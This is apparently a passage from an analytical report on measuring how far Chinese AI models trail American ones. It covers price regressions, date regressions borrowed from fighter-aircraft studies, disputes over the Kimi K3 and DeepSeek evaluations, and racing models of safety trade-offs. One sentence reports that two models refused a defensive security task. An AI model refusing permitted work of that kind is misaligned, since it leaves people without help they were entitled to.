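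Both versions can also compare developers. The equation above assumes that an extra point of quality raises the price by the same factor for both developers. An analyst who doubts this can fit the regression to the leader's models alone, then use it to estimate what the leader would charge for a model as good as the trailer's.

### An eight-point gap at a fifth of the price

Suppose the trailer's best model scores 8 points lower than the leader's and costs one fifth as much. If b is 0.10, the lower quality explains a price ratio of e^(−0.10 × 8), or 0.45. Dividing the actual price ratio, 0.20, by 0.45 gives about 0.45, so the trailer is still about 55% cheaper at equal quality, which corresponds to d = −0.81 in the equation.

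The answer depends heavily on b:

| b | Price ratio that quality explains | Trailer's discount at equal quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 70% |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 34% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 1% |

If prices rise steeply enough with quality, an 80% discount is normal for a model that is 8 points worse. The price in the equation should be the cost per task where possible.

### What studies of AI prices have found

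Only a few studies of this kind cover language models, and Zhu's is the most detailed. It combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale that Zhu fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores using a method related to item response theory. The main regression covers 500 models and runs from January 2025 to July 2026. It uses overlapping 13-month windows, a compromise that lets b change gradually.

Matched-model indexes fell by 7% a year over this period, while Zhu's hedonic index fell by 40% a year, with a 95% range of 10% to 59%. The average list price rose slightly, so the whole fall in Zhu's index came from better models. Half of the total change came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, though the uncertainty over so short a period is large.

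The other estimates measure somewhat different things:

| Study | Period | What is held constant | Price fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | January 2025 to July 2026 | The model | 7% |
| Zhu, hedonic | January 2025 to July 2026 | Score on a capability scale | 40% |
| OECD | January 2024 to April 2026 | Quality index built from benchmarks | about 50% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | Score on one benchmark, best-value models only | 81% (science), 91% (mathematics) |

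The OECD figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), which reports a total fall of nearly 80% over the 27 months. Its prices, like Zhu's, are per token. The OECD's *AIKoD data* describes an adjustment for the hidden tokens that reasoning models produce. As written, the adjustment multiplies the output price by the share of output tokens that the user sees, which would make reasoning models look cheaper instead of more expensive. The fraction may be upside down in the description.

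The faster fall that Gundlach and colleagues found is partly due to their choice of models. When they included every model instead of only those that offered the best value at release, the rate was little more than half as large.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but couldn't establish whether it had risen or fallen. The number of tokens each model uses per task came from measurements in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months.

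These studies mostly measure how fast prices fell, not which developer is cheaper at equal quality. Zhu's regression can include a separate effect for each provider, but Zhu uses these effects only to check the overall trend, which becomes slightly steeper when they are included. The nearest thing to a published estimate of d comes from Demirer and colleagues, who compared open and closed models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models. Open models were about 90% cheaper at the same score on the Artificial Analysis index, which corresponds to a d of −2.3.

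In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) compared developers using *data envelopment analysis*, which measures each product against the best ones available instead of against an average line. Only two of the 318 models on sale in March 2026 were on Du's frontier, both from Liquid and priced at $0.01 per million tokens. Anthropic's models had an average efficiency of 0.04 and OpenAI's 0.12, where 1 is the best possible. But Du used a version with price as the only input and quality as the only output, so efficiency is just quality points per dollar. By that measure, a model that scores 20 and costs $0.01 is 20 times as efficient as one that scores 100 and costs $1, even if it can't do the customer's job. The results therefore reflect how cheap small models are more than which developer offers the best value to someone who needs a strong one.

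### Predicting a date from performance

To estimate a lag, the analyst fits an equation that predicts a product's release date from its performance. The predicted date is when a product that good would have been normal. The predicted date minus the actual date is the product's lead over the trend, and a negative value means the product came out late and lagged the trend.

Alexander and Nelson developed this technique for aircraft turbine engines at RAND in 1972. Nelson and Timson refined it in *Relating Technology to Acquisition Costs* (1974). They dated each engine by when it passed a 150-hour qualification test, and predicted that date from its technical characteristics. They then added the predicted date to the usual variables in formulas for estimating what engines cost to develop and produce, which improved the estimates.

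RAND also used turbine engines to compare the superpowers. Perry (1973), in *Comparisons of Soviet and U.S. Technology*, showed that an analyst could establish how far Soviet engine technology had advanced, and argued that the method would work in several other areas. Cost was a separate question from technological lag, as it is for AI models. Perry also found that in aircraft development, the Soviet military system appeared to be more efficient than the American one and could probably produce more designs for less money.

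A study of American jet fighters shows how the date equation works in detail. Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006), in *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, used a regression that Joseph Martino had published earlier. It predicts the date of an aircraft's first flight from four characteristics. Martino fitted it to 26 aircraft, and Inman and colleagues refitted it to the 19 that first flew before 1960. Each characteristic adds a number of years to the predicted date:

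| Improvement | Years added, 19 aircraft to 1959 | Years added, 26 aircraft to 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed higher by half of Mach 1 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| One more flying hour between failures | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 pounds more payload | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 miles more range for its long-range missiles | 3.4 | 1.8 |

The starting point for the 19 aircraft is mid-1937. A hypothetical fighter with a top speed of Mach 2, 1.5 hours between failures, a payload of 2,000 pounds and missiles with a 10-mile range would have a predicted first flight in early 1966. If it had first flown in early 1963, it would have been three years ahead of the trend.

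Bongers and Torres (2014), in *Measuring technological trends*, used the relationship between first-flight dates and performance to compare American fighters with Soviet and Russian ones. The American aircraft were about two years ahead on average over the jet age, but the lead changed sides several times as new models appeared. The F-22 Raptor then gave the United States an unprecedented lead of about 20 years, which Bongers and Torres take as a reason to doubt that Russia can match American progress. The 20 years is how long the historical trend would have taken to cover the gap in performance, so it doesn't predict how long Russia will take, which depends on what Russia spends and what it can copy.

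Inman and colleagues also tested how well such a trend predicts. The regression accounted for 94% of the variation in the dates of the 19 early aircraft (R² = 0.94), with a typical error of about three years. They then used it to predict the first flights of the seven later fighters. Six flew between four and eight years after the predicted date, and the average error for all seven was 6.4 years. Data envelopment analysis did better on the same aircraft, with an average error of 3.7 years. A close fit to past data evidently doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue, and an analyst who trusted the regression would have concluded that nearly every American fighter after 1960 was late.

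The equivalent error for AI would be to use a trend from before reasoning models, when the frontier rose by about 6 ECI points a year. An 8-point gap would then look like a 16-month lag, compared with about 7 months at the recent pace.

### Date on score or score on date

Trend-line lags come from regressing scores on dates. Regressing dates on scores gives a shorter lag from the same data. Call the slopes of the two lines m (points per year) and n (years per point), and let r be the correlation between score and date. If s is the standard deviation of the scores and t that of the dates, then

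m = r × s ÷ t and n = r × t ÷ s

so m × n = r², which for a straight line equals R². The two estimates of the lag are therefore

- score on date: gap ÷ m
- date on score: gap × n = R² × gap ÷ m

With a slope of 14 points a year and an R² of 0.94, an 8-point gap converts to a lag of 6.9 months by the first method and 6.4 months by the second. The two results differ little because the points lie close to the line. If the analyst fitted the line to all models instead of just the record-setting ones, R² might be 0.5, and the second method would halve the lag to 3.4 months.

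Least squares treats all the scatter as error in the variable on the left of the equation, and error in the variable on the right makes the slope too shallow. Regressing scores on dates is therefore better if models miss the line mainly because their scores are noisy, and regressing dates on scores is better if they miss it mainly because companies release models a few weeks early or late. AI data contain both kinds of error, so the best estimate probably lies between the results of the two regressions.

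An earlier table lists the ECI scores of the eight American models that set records from August 2025 to June 2026. Regressing their release dates on their scores gives a line that rises by 21 days per point, with an R² of 0.96. The line predicts that a model with GLM-5.2's score of 152.0 would have come out around 19 October 2025. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, so it was 7.9 months behind. Regressing scores on dates instead gives 8.0 months. The two estimates nearly agree because the lines cross at the average score, which is only four points above GLM-5.2's. With just eight models, the 95% range for the first estimate is 6.0 to 9.8 months, even if GLM-5.2's score is exactly right.

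### Characteristics that nobody measured

A regression can adjust only for the characteristics in its equation. One of Martino's seven later fighters, the F-5E, flew five years before its predicted date and so looked very advanced. But its designers had achieved its good figures by sacrificing range, which wasn't among the four characteristics in the equation. Its range was only 120 miles, the shortest of the aircraft studied. Martino had data on 17 characteristics, but the regression couldn't have separated their effects because there were so few aircraft and many of the characteristics were closely correlated.

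Alexander and Mitchell (1984), in *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products*, tested the approach on milling machines, airliners and turbine engines. They concluded that omitted variables made using characteristics as a shortcut to value and performance "an uncertain undertaking" that could not reliably measure prices or technological change. Alexander had helped invent the date method twelve years earlier.

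The objection applies strongly to AI models. Demirer and colleagues found that open models consistently had less than 30% of the tokens used on OpenRouter, although they were about 90% cheaper at equal measured intelligence. Customers who pay ten times as much for a closed model may be making a mistake, but many are probably paying for something the index doesn't measure, perhaps speed, reliability, data protection or performance on their own tasks. Suppose that in the worked case, customers would need a 30% discount on the leader's price to go without such advantages. The trailer's discount at equal quality then falls from 55% to 36%.

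Economists can partly correct price indexes for unmeasured quality. If a product costs more than its measured characteristics explain, the unexplained part of its price probably reflects something buyers value. Cafarella and colleagues include this unexplained part from one period when they predict the price change to the next. This helps track prices over time, but it can't settle a comparison between developers. In that comparison, the analyst needs to interpret the unexplained difference itself, which may reflect unmeasured quality, greater efficiency or a different profit margin.

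Date regressions have the same weakness. A developer that trains mainly for an index's benchmarks can produce a model with an impressive predicted date, much as the F-5E's designers achieved one for their aircraft by giving up range.

### Scores with uncertain spacing

Unlike a computer's memory, which anyone can check, an AI model's capability score is an estimate that depends on which benchmarks went into it. A hedonic regression also assumes that each additional point multiplies the price by the same factor, but Demirer and colleagues warn that a point on the Artificial Analysis index may not mean the same improvement at every level.

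Zhu tested how much this matters by rebuilding the scale without six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models. Those six worked differently for models released in different years, possibly because of leaked questions. The original and rebuilt scales ranked 496 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.998. Yet when Zhu took the scores at face value, the estimated price decline was 59% a year on the original scale and 32% on the rebuilt one. Removing the benchmarks had changed the distances between models, and the estimated value of quality had roughly halved.

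A matched-date lag on one scale avoids this problem, but a lag from a regression doesn't, because whether a trend is a straight line depends on how the scale spaces its scores.

### Prices that don't reflect costs

A hedonic regression describes what companies charge, which may be far from what it costs them to run their models. Suppose the trailer in the worked case charges one fifth of the leader's price only because it has just cut its price by 75%, as DeepSeek did in 2026. Before the cut, it charged four fifths of the leader's price, which was 78% more than the regression predicts for its quality. In the regression, the trailer would go from expensive to cheap for its quality without any change in technology.

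Du tries to detect market power from prices. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, and DeepSeek then began selling R1 for $0.55. Du argues that if reasoning were inherently expensive, nobody could have sold it profitably at that price. The argument would work if DeepSeek was making a profit and the two models were equally costly to run, but we can't determine either from the prices alone. Gundlach and colleagues' separate trend for open-weight models is less affected by this problem, but it measures how fast costs fall, not the difference in costs between developers.

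### Too few models and changing values

Hundreds of language models are on the market, so price regressions have enough data overall, unlike the fighter studies, but they have little on the best models. If all the leader's best models score between 155 and 163 and all the trailer's between 147 and 152, the regression can't compare the two developers at the same score. We then have to estimate b from price differences within each developer's narrow range of scores, and values of 0.05 and 0.20 may fit almost equally well. In the worked case, that is the difference between a 70% discount and almost none. Adding cheap, small models makes the estimate of b more precise, but buyers may value an extra point differently among small models than at the frontier.

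The value of quality also changes over time. In Zhu's regressions, taken at face value, the effect of one standard deviation of capability on ln(price) fell from 1.24 in the window ending in early 2025 to 0.63 in the window ending in July 2026. If a trailer is one standard deviation behind and charges a third of the leader's price, its price is 15% above the price expected for its quality using the early figure, and 37% below it using the later one. Even the direction of the change is uncertain, because without the six suspect benchmarks the effect rose from 0.27 to 0.49. An analyst can use short windows to keep b up to date, but each contains fewer models, so one unusual release can move the result.

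## How a claim about the gap can be tilted, and how to check one

Every method described so far leaves the analyst some choices, so someone who wants the gap to look small or large can usually make it look that way without publishing a false number. An honest analyst may make the same choices for good reasons. The figures published about Kimi K3 in July 2026 show how widely results can vary even if nobody tries to tilt them, since they all describe one model and most appeared within about a week of its announcement.

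### Kimi K3 on different measures

Most of the lags below come from scaling01. The ranking for front-end code, which produces the part of a website that visitors see, comes from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The hacking results come from UK AISI and CAISI, and the exact percentages come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

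| Measure | Kimi K3's result | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes on front-end code | first, 48 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 | none |
| Moonshot's 35 benchmarks, number of wins | ahead of Opus 4.8, behind Fable 5 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest models | 57, between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | | 2.9 |
| Preliminary ECI, nearest models | 155.5 | 4.4–5.3 |
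| Preliminary ECI, trend lines | | 6.1 |
| FrontierMath | below GPT-5.2 Pro | more than 7 |
| ECI, forward-looking | level with Mythos Preview between December 2026 and March 2027 | 8.6–11 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models | not estimated |
| Simulated company network (hacking) | step 17 of 32, against 28.5 | not estimated |

On the benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. By these tests the lag was between 37 and 49 days, the 1.2 to 1.6 months in the table, because K3 lost most comparisons with Fable 5, which was 37 days old, and won most with Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old. A comparison with Sol alone would suggest that Moonshot was a week behind at most, since K3 won most of those tests and OpenAI had launched Sol only seven days earlier.

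The win over Sol is also narrow. If two models were equally good and the tests were independent, chance would produce a split of 19 to 16 or wider about three times in four. Counting wins ignores the margins too, so a loss by one point counts the same as a loss by fifty.

Twelve of the 35 benchmarks test vision, twelve test agents, eight test coding and three test knowledge and reasoning. scaling01 points out that none covers hacking, biology, chemistry or long documents, and that the list has no serious mathematics. If the list had included three more tests that Sol won, the count would have been tied. Moonshot also ran K3 at maximum effort throughout. Mowshowitz writes in *On Kimi K3* that at this setting K3 typically uses many more tokens than Fable or Sol on similar tests.

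The Artificial Analysis index gives the same lag as Moonshot's tests, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because coding and agent tests make up 58% of the index and 57% (20 of 35) of Moonshot's benchmarks. The preliminary ECI, which rested mostly on mathematics, science and factual knowledge, gives a lag more than three months longer.

Epoch AI's later scores support the preliminary estimate. In the September 2026 edition, K3 scores between 156 and 158. Public American models had reached 156 about 5.3 months before K3 came out and 158 about 4.4 months before, which gives the same range as the preliminary estimate.

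Using trend lines instead of the nearest models adds 1.4 months to the gap on the Artificial Analysis index and 0.8 months on the ECI, based on scaling01's central estimates. scaling01 prefers trend lines, but concedes that they could put K3 at a disadvantage if it marked a real break in the Chinese trend. If the trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI.

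The largest figures, 8.6 to 11 months, are forward-looking. A writer who wants a big number can quote them next to a backward-looking estimate from another source, and few readers will notice that the two measure different things.

How far K3 trails in hacking depends on which American models it is compared with. The leading ones beat it by 44 points on ExploitBench. In CAISI's earlier assessment of GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on the same test, only 8.5 points above K3. GLM-5.2's score rose from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two rounds of testing, so they weren't identical, but that 3-point change is small compared with the difference between 8.5 and 44.

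The simulated network shows that the scoring method can greatly change the measured gap, even within one test. K3 got 60% as far as the leading models on average but completed the whole attack only about a sixth as often as the best two, so "60% as good" and "a sixth as good" are both defensible summaries.

UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models without their system-level safeguards, and K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. For someone defending a network who can use only the public versions, the gap may be smaller or reversed. Mowshowitz mentions reports that K3 carried out a defensive task that Sol and Fable had refused.

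K3's weakness at hacking is probably real. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic's safeguards block requests for it. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training on Fable's output. The hacking scores fit that accusation, but they would look the same if Moonshot had simply put little hacking material into K3's training.

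### "Erased" and "remains behind"

The day after Moonshot's announcement, Axios ran a headline that China had "just erased America's AI lead". Its evidence was that K3 came first in Arena's front-end ranking, placed above Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking, and cost 40% less than Opus 4.8. But Fable 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as Anthropic's flagship in June, so beating the older model doesn't show that the lead was gone.

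Axios also compared K3's Arena results with CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind in April, and suggested that this lead may have collapsed. The two results come from different tests. On the ECI, which covers both models, the lag fell from 8.5 months for DeepSeek's model to about five for K3. Axios was right that the gap had shrunk, but more than half of it remained on this measure.

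After the hacking results came out, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that they showed K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" and that the United States continued to lead in frontier AI. CAISI, which is part of Lutnick's department, produced the assessment with AISI. The two institutes call it preliminary, and even after an update on 12 August it covers only hacking, so it can't establish who leads in AI as a whole.

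Lutnick's conclusion is still much better supported than the Axios headline, because it matches both the broad indexes and Moonshot's own account. In its announcement, quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), Moonshot concedes that K3's overall performance "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", Fable 5 and Sol.

Other commentators estimated the gap at anywhere from a few weeks to eight months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggests three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. Mowshowitz estimates at least four months and most likely six. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates about eight, looking only at the first stage of training, which he judged from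 the mathematics K3 can do without writing out its reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt was pleasantly surprised by K3, so his estimate reflects what he measured more than a low opinion of the model.

### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6, or about two months behind, while CAISI's results put it about eight months behind. CAISI attributes the difference to tests missing from DeepSeek's report, and names three on which the model did worse: ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive.

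Critics doubt that a government agency can be neutral about its own country's companies. In an online discussion headed *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, one commenter thought it most likely that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests. But the commenter also set out a less charitable reading, that American models had come out best on benchmarks "that only the US government can run". An evaluator who looks harder for faults in some models' runs than in others' can tilt the result, and the commenter wouldn't be surprised if a Chinese evaluation reached the opposite conclusion. (The heading itself goes beyond CAISI, which describes a fairly steady American lead of roughly eight months.)

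The charge about the tests is only partly right. CAISI chose the 285 puzzles in CTF-Archive, but took them from a platform that Arizona State University developed. ARC-AGI-2 belongs to a private foundation. The charge does hold for PortBench, which CAISI built and whose questions it keeps private. CAISI had not yet released a detailed account of how PortBench works when it published the evaluation.

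Readers can use CAISI's scores to check roughly how much the measured gap depends on tests that outsiders can't inspect. Leaving PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 out of the average of nine tests reduces GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek's model from 14.4 points to 9.0, and Opus 4.6's from 4.8 to 1.4. If the five domains are weighted equally instead, leaving out the two tests reduces the leads from 20.0 to 13.4 and from 7.7 to 4.0. GPT-5.5's lead is still substantial without them.

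A critic who also excludes CTF-Archive gets DeepSeek's answer, since V4 Pro is slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 on the remaining six tests. So the two sides disagree more about which tests should count than about how well the model did. There is a good case for keeping all three disputed tests, because GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both score 90% or more on four of the other six, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

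To address the suspicion of bias, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and used the settings DeepSeek recommends. It also controlled the agent software and token budgets across models, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond.

These precautions deal with some of the objections. Tests fixed in advance can still favour American models, and outsiders can verify that they were fixed in advance only if the evaluator publishes a dated list before testing. Reproducing the GPQA score is good evidence that CAISI had installed the model correctly. But GPQA consists of questions and answers, so a fault in the software that runs agents could lower the PortBench and hacking scores without affecting the GPQA score. AISI acknowledges a related problem in its own work. It probably underestimates the best performance of open-weight models slightly, because it didn't tune its set-up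 for them.

CAISI's presentation is also a little one-sided. One chart shows the benchmarks DeepSeek reported beside benchmarks from CAISI's own set, but includes only the CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro lags. CAISI discloses this in the caption, and its eight-month estimate uses the full set. It also reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper on most tests, which an agency determined to discredit DeepSeek would be unlikely to do.

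The best support for CAISI's estimate of eight months comes from the ECI, which is independent of the government and gives 8.5 months when dates are matched. The Artificial Analysis index is also independent but gives only 2.2 months. So CAISI's figure depends on measuring general ability with a broad range of hard tests, not on the agency's interests.

### Who gains from a large or a small gap

It is easy to assume that each interested party wants the gap to look a particular way. Most of them can use either answer:

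| Group | What a small gap helps them argue | What a large gap helps them argue |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing developers | Customers and investors should take them seriously | Their government should support them |
| Leading developers | Rules that slow them down would hand the lead to rivals | Their prices and valuations are justified |
| Chip sellers | Export controls have failed | Sales abroad are no threat to the lead |
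| Supporters of export controls | The controls need tightening | The controls are working |
| Supporters of subsidies at home | The country needs help to stay ahead | Public money has paid off |
| Supporters of AI regulation | Dangerous abilities will soon spread | There is time to be careful |

People have made several of these arguments about K3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks used the model to renew his argument for "permissionless innovation". It also mentions chief executives who say they can't slow down for fear that China will catch up. Mowshowitz complains that each new Chinese success brings calls to sell China more chips, which he considers self-defeating. He says many people want another "DeepSeek moment", including supporters of open models and people who just want OpenAI and Anthropic to fail.

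A reported gap can also move share prices quickly. When K3 came out, Google's shares fell 4.4% in a day, SpaceX's 3.1% and Nvidia's more than 2%. Moonshot then told investors that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report that Mowshowitz relays. A company about to sell shares has a reason to want good benchmark results in the news, but that isn't evidence that it distorted any.

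Politicians can argue both that the gap is small and that it is larger than it looks. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two U.S. House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report credits the models with "near-frontier performance" and says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The small measured gap supports the chairmen's call to build an American alternative, and the extraction claim lets them maintain that the American lead in research is larger than the scores suggest.

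Knowing who produced a figure doesn't tell a reader which way it is biased. A reader who dismisses every source with a stake in the result will have very little evidence left, because those sources include the developers, their governments and many commentators.

### Selective reporting and mere motive

Solid evidence of selection exists in only a few cases. Singh and colleagues documented the clearest one on Arena, where developers tested several private versions of a model and published the one they preferred. Their records include the number of versions, so the finding doesn't rest on guesses about motives.

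Moonshot's list of 35 benchmarks is selective in a weaker sense. It visibly leaves out hacking and hard mathematics, and other people's tests found K3 weak at both. Nobody has shown that Moonshot ran such tests and hid the results. Leaving out these areas could mislead a customer just as much as hiding results would, but only hiding results would be dishonest.

The case against DeepSeek is weaker still. Of the three tests that CAISI singles out, DeepSeek could have chosen to leave out only ARC-AGI-2. It couldn't have reported a PortBench score, because CAISI doesn't share that test, and CAISI selected the CTF-Archive set itself.

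Clark, who works at Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 for the well-known benchmarks, citing "some brittleness" in how the model behaves. The evidence is mixed. K3's poor results in mathematics and hacking could reflect weakness in those subjects rather than tuning. On AA-Briefcase, an office-work test whose tasks are all private, K3 scored 1,543, second only to Fable 5's 1,574 and 727 points above Moonshot's previous model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot can't have trained on those tasks, but it could have trained on office work in general.

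The same test undermines the popular claim that K3 almost equals the best American models at a much lower price. On AA-Briefcase, K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8. The 40% saving in the Axios story comes from elsewhere, so a writer who combines it with the AA-Briefcase ranking describes a deal that was not available to any customer. The error is hard to spot because each half of the claim can be accurate.

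Disclosure helps readers judge an analyst's choices. Before working out K3's ECI score, scaling01 said they would have guessed 156 to 157, and that others expected 158 to 159. They also explained why they trust the ECI more than the Artificial Analysis index, then published the lag on both. A reader who disagrees can use the other figure.

### How to check a claim

A lag or a percentage can't be checked until the reader knows how someone produced it. Six questions cover most of what can go wrong:

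1. **Which models?** Find out whether the comparison includes unreleased models, and whether the "American model" that a rival has beaten was still the best one. Opus 4.8 no longer was when K3 passed it.
2. **Which dates?** Check that both sides are dated by the same kind of event, and whether the figure comes from the day of a big release, when the lag is at its lowest.
3. **Which tests?** Look for whole subjects that are missing and for tests on which every model scores above 90%.
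4. **Which weights?** A list of benchmarks has weights even if nobody chose them. Moonshot's 12 vision tests make vision a third of any simple count.
5. **Which scale?** A percentage has to be a percentage of something. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave "around 3 percent". Those numbers look like one falling series, but they belong together only if they come from the same scores, divided by the same thing.
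6. **Which matching rule?** Artificial Analysis describes K3's score of 57 as comparable to those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. If "comparable" is good enough, as it is in CAISI's estimates, the match can be GPT-5.5 and the lag becomes 2.8 months instead of 1.2 to 1.6.

Tracing a figure to its origin also helps. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI had published the same number for open-weight models in May, using the lenient rule described earlier. If Mozilla took its figure from Epoch AI, the two figures are one estimate and shouldn't count as agreement.

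The reader can then recompute the figure with other reasonable answers to the six questions, which often takes only a few minutes because many evaluators publish their scores and the release dates are public. The choices didn't matter much if the conclusion stays the same. If it changes, the reader can see which choice it depends on and decide whether that choice fits the purpose.

A change to an index can make it hard to check whether a gap has grown. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days, a lag of 3.1 months, on an index called Progress Index v1. The same article puts the model 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis index, where K3 had been three points behind in July. The gap seems to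 have almost quadrupled, but Artificial Analysis had changed half the weight of its index in October. Finding out whether Moonshot fell back would require scores for K3 and its July rivals on the new version.

A claim about the gap should give a range and explain why it is that wide. When K3 was released, its backward-looking lag was about four to six months in general ability, one to three months on a mix dominated by coding and agent tasks, and more than seven months on very hard mathematics. It had no lag in front-end code. A single average would hide these differences, which are the most useful part of the result because a web designer and a mathematician should draw opposite conclusions about the model.

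An analysis deserves more trust if the analyst chose the models, dates, indexes and matching rule before seeing the scores. Anyone can do this by publishing a short, dated note of those choices before the next big release. The choices may still be bad, but the analyst will have made them without knowing what answer each option would give.

Private tests deserve more weight when more than one party runs them, preferably parties with opposing interests. AISI and CAISI jointly tested K3's hacking ability, which makes a careless mistake less likely, but they belong to allied governments and ran only one evaluation between them. A stronger check would have an American and a Chinese institute each write a private test, and a third party run both tests on the same models with the same budgets. If the American models led on both tests by similar margins, critics could no longer attribute the lead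 to a test's sponsor. If each country's models led on that country's own test, the institutes could exchange questions and look for the tasks that caused the difference.

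## What the choice of measure does to conclusions about an AI race

An estimate of the gap can affect the race itself. A developer that believes a rival is close behind may skip safety work to stay ahead, while one that believes it has a long lead may slow down. Two formal models of technology races cover when a gap leads to more risk-taking. Their results partly conflict on whether it is safer for the rivals to know the size of the gap.

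### How the gap affects risk-taking

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

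A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. If e, the team's *enmity*, is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ (delta). The second team can win only by setting its safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The two are equal when

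s = Δ ÷ e

At full enmity, a lead of 0.6 allows the leader a safety level of 0.6, which means a 40% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.2, the chance is 80%. If the leader chose a higher safety level in either case, the second team would have a reason to overtake it.

The formula also shows how a wrong estimate of the lead could change the risk, which the paper mentions only as a possible extension. Suppose the true lead is 0.6 at full enmity. If both teams think it is 0.2, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2, which doubles the risk of disaster from 40% to 80%. If the leader thinks it is 0.9 and the second team knows the truth, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, and the second team can overtake it with a level just under 0.3. The risk is then just over 70%, so both errors make a disaster more likely.

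Only the leader's distance to its nearest rival matters in this model. The gap between countries can therefore look comfortable while the leader is under pressure from a company in its own country, as Anthropic was from xAI on Arena in March 2026.

The model measures the gap by how much safety the trailing developer would have to give up to catch up, which no published index does. A lag in months comes closer to that measure if we know how long safety work takes. Kimi K3 lags by about five months on the ECI and about 1.2 months on the Artificial Analysis index. If skipping safety tests saves about a month, doing so would nearly close the gap on the Artificial Analysis index but not on the ECI, so the choice of index could decide whether the race looks dangerous.

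Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know nobody's, including their own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster with two teams:

| Enmity | μ | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A larger μ means that capability matters more to the outcome and skipping precautions matters less. According to the paper's summary, the danger increases as teams know more, but the last row is an exception, as noted in the main text. More competitors also increase the danger when everyone's capability is known. With five teams instead of two, the 42% in the first row rises to 67%.

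In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A state with a net lead of k wins with probability σ(m × k), where σ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory and m is the race's *decisiveness*. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning if m is 1 and 95% if m is 10.

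Knowing the gap has two opposite effects on risk. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. The second effect outweighs the first only when small leads are decisive. In the paper's main illustration, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge when m exceeds 6. With the same values but no luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% whether knowledge is public or private, so the illustration is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

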